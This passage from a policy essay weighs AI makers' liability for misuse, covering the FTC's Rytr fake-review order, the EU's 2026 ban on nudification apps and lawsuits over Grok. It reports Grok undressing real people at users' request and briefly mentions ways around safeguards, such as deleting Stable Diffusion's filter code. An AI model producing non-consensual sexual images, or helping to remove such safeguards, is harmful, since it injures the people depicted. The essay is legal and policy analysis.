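The FTC also concluded that the unfairness claim failed. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The FTC found that the complaint showed no likely injury and gave no evidence for its claim that the feature had little or no legitimate use.

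The missing evidence seriously weakens the 2024 case, because a review that stays on a subscriber's computer deceives nobody. But the usage records deserved more weight than the FTC gave them in 2025. Someone who generates 1,000 reviews in a month would have to try about 33 products a day to write them all honestly. A company that sees such numbers has reason to look into them, even if it can't be sure the reviews are dishonest.

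Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, argued in a 2024 dissent that the theory against Rytr would apply equally to the makers of pencils, typewriters and word processors. This is a good objection to banning everything that can produce a fake review, but a weaker one to the narrower order, because Rytr's tool, unlike a pencil, could invent a customer's experience.

No court has ruled on either position. An outgoing majority of commissioners approved the 2024 settlement over two dissents. One of the dissenters was chairman by the time the commission set the settlement aside in 2025, by a vote of 2–0 according to the FTC. The White House had told the agency to review orders that burdened AI innovation, and the 2025 decision cites no new facts about Rytr. The FTC also wrote to companies about its 2024 rule against fake reviews. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2026) took the letters as a sign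 that the agency would pursue the people who publish fake reviews instead of the tools.

### An argument for liability

The case for holding a maker liable has five premises:

1. The product makes a harmful act much easier than it would otherwise be.
2. The maker knows, or could reasonably foresee, that people will use the product this way.
3. The maker could prevent much of the harm at a cost clearly smaller than the harm.
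4. The maker doesn't take those precautions.
5. Anyone who makes a harm easier, and neglects such precautions against it, owes something to the victims.

If all five premises are true, the maker is answerable for part of the harm, and the user remains answerable too. The fifth premise is a moral claim, but it is familiar from other settings. If a hotel hangs its master keys in the lobby and someone uses one to rob a guest's room, most people would say the hotel owes the guest something.

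The other four depend on the product. For fake reviews, they come out like this:

| Premise | Review generator | General chatbot | Word processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the act much easier | Yes, at a click | Yes, after a typed request | Hardly, because the user writes every sentence |
| Misuse is foreseeable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cheap precautions exist | Yes, such as a monthly cap | Some, such as refusing bulk requests | No, because the maker would have to monitor private documents |
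| Maker neglects them | Depends on the company | Depends on the company | There is nothing to neglect |

Misuse is foreseeable for all three products, so foreseeability can't distinguish them. A law that relied on it alone would cover pencil makers, as Ferguson warned. The first and third premises account for most of the difference between the products. They also explain why a word processor moves to the chatbot column when its maker adds an AI assistant that drafts text.

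The third premise is easiest to satisfy for the review generator. Suppose honest subscribers never write more than ten reviews a month, and the company sets a monthly cap of 20. The cap wouldn't affect them, but a subscriber who wanted 1,000 fakes in a month would need 50 accounts. A chatbot's maker could have it refuse a request for 500 reviews of one restaurant, but a request for a single fake review looks the same as a request from someone who ate there.

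A chatbot company might dispute the first premise by arguing that a dozen rivals would write the same fake review. That does reduce the harm it could prevent by acting alone. But if every company could use this excuse, none would be answerable, even when together they could have prevented most of the fake reviews. Legislators can avoid this problem by requiring the same precautions of all of them.

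### The EU ban on undressing apps

The EU did this for sexual images in July 2026, when it amended the AI Act (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The amendment bans certain AI systems that produce realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

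A company breaks the ban by putting a system on the market in either of two cases. In the first, producing such material is the system's intended purpose. In the second, the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can get it without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. In symbols, the ban applies when

*P* or (*F* and not *S*)

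where *P* means that the system has the forbidden purpose, *F* that the forbidden result is foreseeable and reproducible, and *S* that the safeguards are adequate. The ban therefore doesn't depend on ability alone. A forbidden purpose is enough by itself, while ability counts only when safeguards are missing. The regulation's introductory notes, called recitals, state that providers may still develop the technical capability.

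| System | Purpose (*P*) | Foreseeable result (*F*) | Safeguards (*S*) | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An app sold for undressing strangers | Yes | Yes | Makes no difference | Yes |
| A photo editor that produces nudes of real people on a plain request | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same editor with effective filters | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A clothes try-on app that can't expose intimate parts | No | No | Not needed | No |

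Regulators must consider a system's "user-facing functionalities" as well as its training and capabilities when judging whether a result is foreseeable. Adding an upload button could therefore bring a product under the ban even if the model stayed the same. An app for adults who want nude pictures of themselves can remain on sale only if it has a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. The checkboxes that Consumer Reports found in voice products would probably not qualify.

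Other wordings would have put more weight on what a system can do. Ireland supported a ban on systems that "enable" such material, according to a document from the Council of the EU (2026), but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. The law firm Slaughter and May summarises the European Parliament's earlier text as a very broad ban with an exemption for developers who had taken effective safety measures.

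The final ban doesn't cover realistic, partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts, so it would not apply to many of the pictures from the scandal that preceded it. In January 2026, most people who asked Grok to undress adults wanted them shown in bikinis or underwear. Other laws may cover those pictures, and the ban itself could cover any that expose a woman's nipples or buttocks through transparent clothing.

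Several terms also need interpretation. Safeguards must "reliably prevent" the material, but the regulation sets no maximum failure rate. Under the recitals, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. In OpenAI's own tests, its image filters let through about one hostile request in 100. A regulator could call that state of the art or decide that it isn't reliable prevention.

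What counts as a "significant technical modification" is just as uncertain for open-weight models. Deleting the few lines of code that switched on Stable Diffusion's safety filter hardly seems significant, but training a model on pornography for weeks probably is. Adding a ready-made LoRA file, which takes little skill once somebody else has trained it, falls between the two. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

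In April, AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that providers who take proper precautions shouldn't be liable when other people misuse or jailbreak their systems, and warned of side effects for open-source AI. The regulation partly follows that advice. A provider must anticipate foreseeable ways around its safeguards, but what counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how it released the system, including whether as open source.

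The ban also covers *deployers*, the Act's term for people who use AI systems in their work, if they use a system to make the forbidden material. But as Allmendinger and colleagues note, someone who uses AI privately is not a deployer under the Act. A pupil who uses AI to make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph therefore doesn't break this ban, though they may be committing a crime under national law.

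Enforcement had barely begun in the first days of December. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU. These sites are the easiest cases to judge under the purpose test, so better definitions won't remove them. The Commission may have more influence over the companies that help people find such apps. On the day the ban began, the Commission demanded information from Apple, Google and Meta about how they keep these apps off their platforms, according to Benton's *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (2026).

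### Where the Grok cases stand

In June 2026, Canada's privacy commissioner ruled against the companies for failing to demonstrate that Grok's safeguards worked. It is easier to show that such proof is missing than to establish how many pictures the safeguards failed to stop.

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, has been investigating X since 12 January. When it last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), on 14 October, it had not concluded whether X had broken its duties on illegal content. Ofcom had discovered that some age-restricted pornography was accessible to accounts that hadn't proved their users were adults. X fixed that problem, which wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom then set aside the child-protection part of the case, without a finding, to concentrate on illegal content. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million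 or 10 per cent of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act generally covers an image made by a chatbot only if users can share it with other users of the service, the chatbot searched the internet to make it, or it is pornographic. The regulator could therefore investigate images that Grok posted on X, but not the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app. The Act focuses on built-in distribution and largely leaves private generation to the criminal law. Since 6 February 2026, it has been a crime in the UK to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent.

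The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. It had not announced a decision by 3 December, when the legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) wrote in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of the three annual risk reports X had published mentioned Grok as a risk. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because Grok is either part of X or a related system.

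Its answer will also affect the new ban. When a company builds an AI system into a very large platform, the Commission starts its examination of the system with the platform's own risk assessment. If a company can leave a chatbot out of that assessment, the Commission will have no assessment of the chatbot to start from.

The claims in the American cases are still allegations. On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI company. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes these as the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over the images. According to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Virginia alleges that the companies "intentionally released a product that inundated their platforms with CSAM". The company responded with a long statement about protecting children.

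*Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), sets out the states' different legal theories. Both states allege that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards. A court could accept that claim without deciding whether a maker is responsible for what its product enables, and a company could avoid similar claims by promising less. Oregon also claims that the companies broke its trade law simply by supplying Grok without proper protections, which comes much closer to the argument for liability. Grok published its pictures, which gives the states an advantage the FTC lacked against Rytr.

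Three teenagers in Tennessee have brought a private lawsuit. According to Harrison Dupré, it describes abusers turning one girl's yearbook and homecoming photographs into sexual material. On 18 November, Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X in California. According to Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), she alleges that Grok removed her hijab and put her in lingerie at other users' request, and that when she reported the pictures, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else. No court has ruled on these claims.

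### Would liability chill useful tools?

Opponents of such liability fear that companies will abandon good products to avoid being sued for bad uses. When the FTC dropped the Rytr order, its consumer protection director objected to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". This objection applies less to the EU's conditional ban than to a ban based on what a system can do, because a general image editor can stay on the EU market if it has good safeguards.

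Uncertainty about what counts as good can still lead companies to drop useful features. Suppose a company with a turnover of €1 billion earns €500,000 a year from a photo editor that its customers value at €5 million. The maximum fine, at 7 per cent of turnover, would be €70 million. If the company's lawyers put the chance of that fine at 1 per cent, the expected cost is €700,000, so the company drops the editor even though its customers lose far more than it does. If clearer guidelines cut the chance to 0.1 per cent, the expected cost would fall to €70,000 and the company would keep the editor. These numbers are invented, apart from the 7 per cent, but the example suggests that vague standards cause much of the chilling effect and that precise guidelines would reduce it.

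Removing liability would create the opposite problem, because the company would then leave the victims out of its calculations. Allmendinger and colleagues offer some evidence that companies overlook harm to outsiders. They compared incidents with companies' filings to investors and found that the filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, which tend to hurt the company itself, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society at large, such as damage to elections or public information. Some privacy and discrimination risks appeared in the filings, and the researchers suggest that this is because victims of those harms can hold companies to account. Their data can't show that liability caused the difference, and a company can disclose a risk without reducing it.

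### Shouldn't the users pay?

The other main objection is that the people who request the pictures are the wrongdoers. xAI acted on that view when it sued a Grok user in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). But courts often divide responsibility for one injury among several people. The user's share should be larger if they worked hard to defeat a reasonable safeguard than if a plain request was enough.

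Holding only users responsible also leaves many victims without a practical remedy. Al-Khatahtbeh alleges that multiple accounts asked Grok for pictures of her. To sue those users, she would have to identify the person behind each account, and some might live abroad or have no money. The company could have refused all of the requests with one filter.
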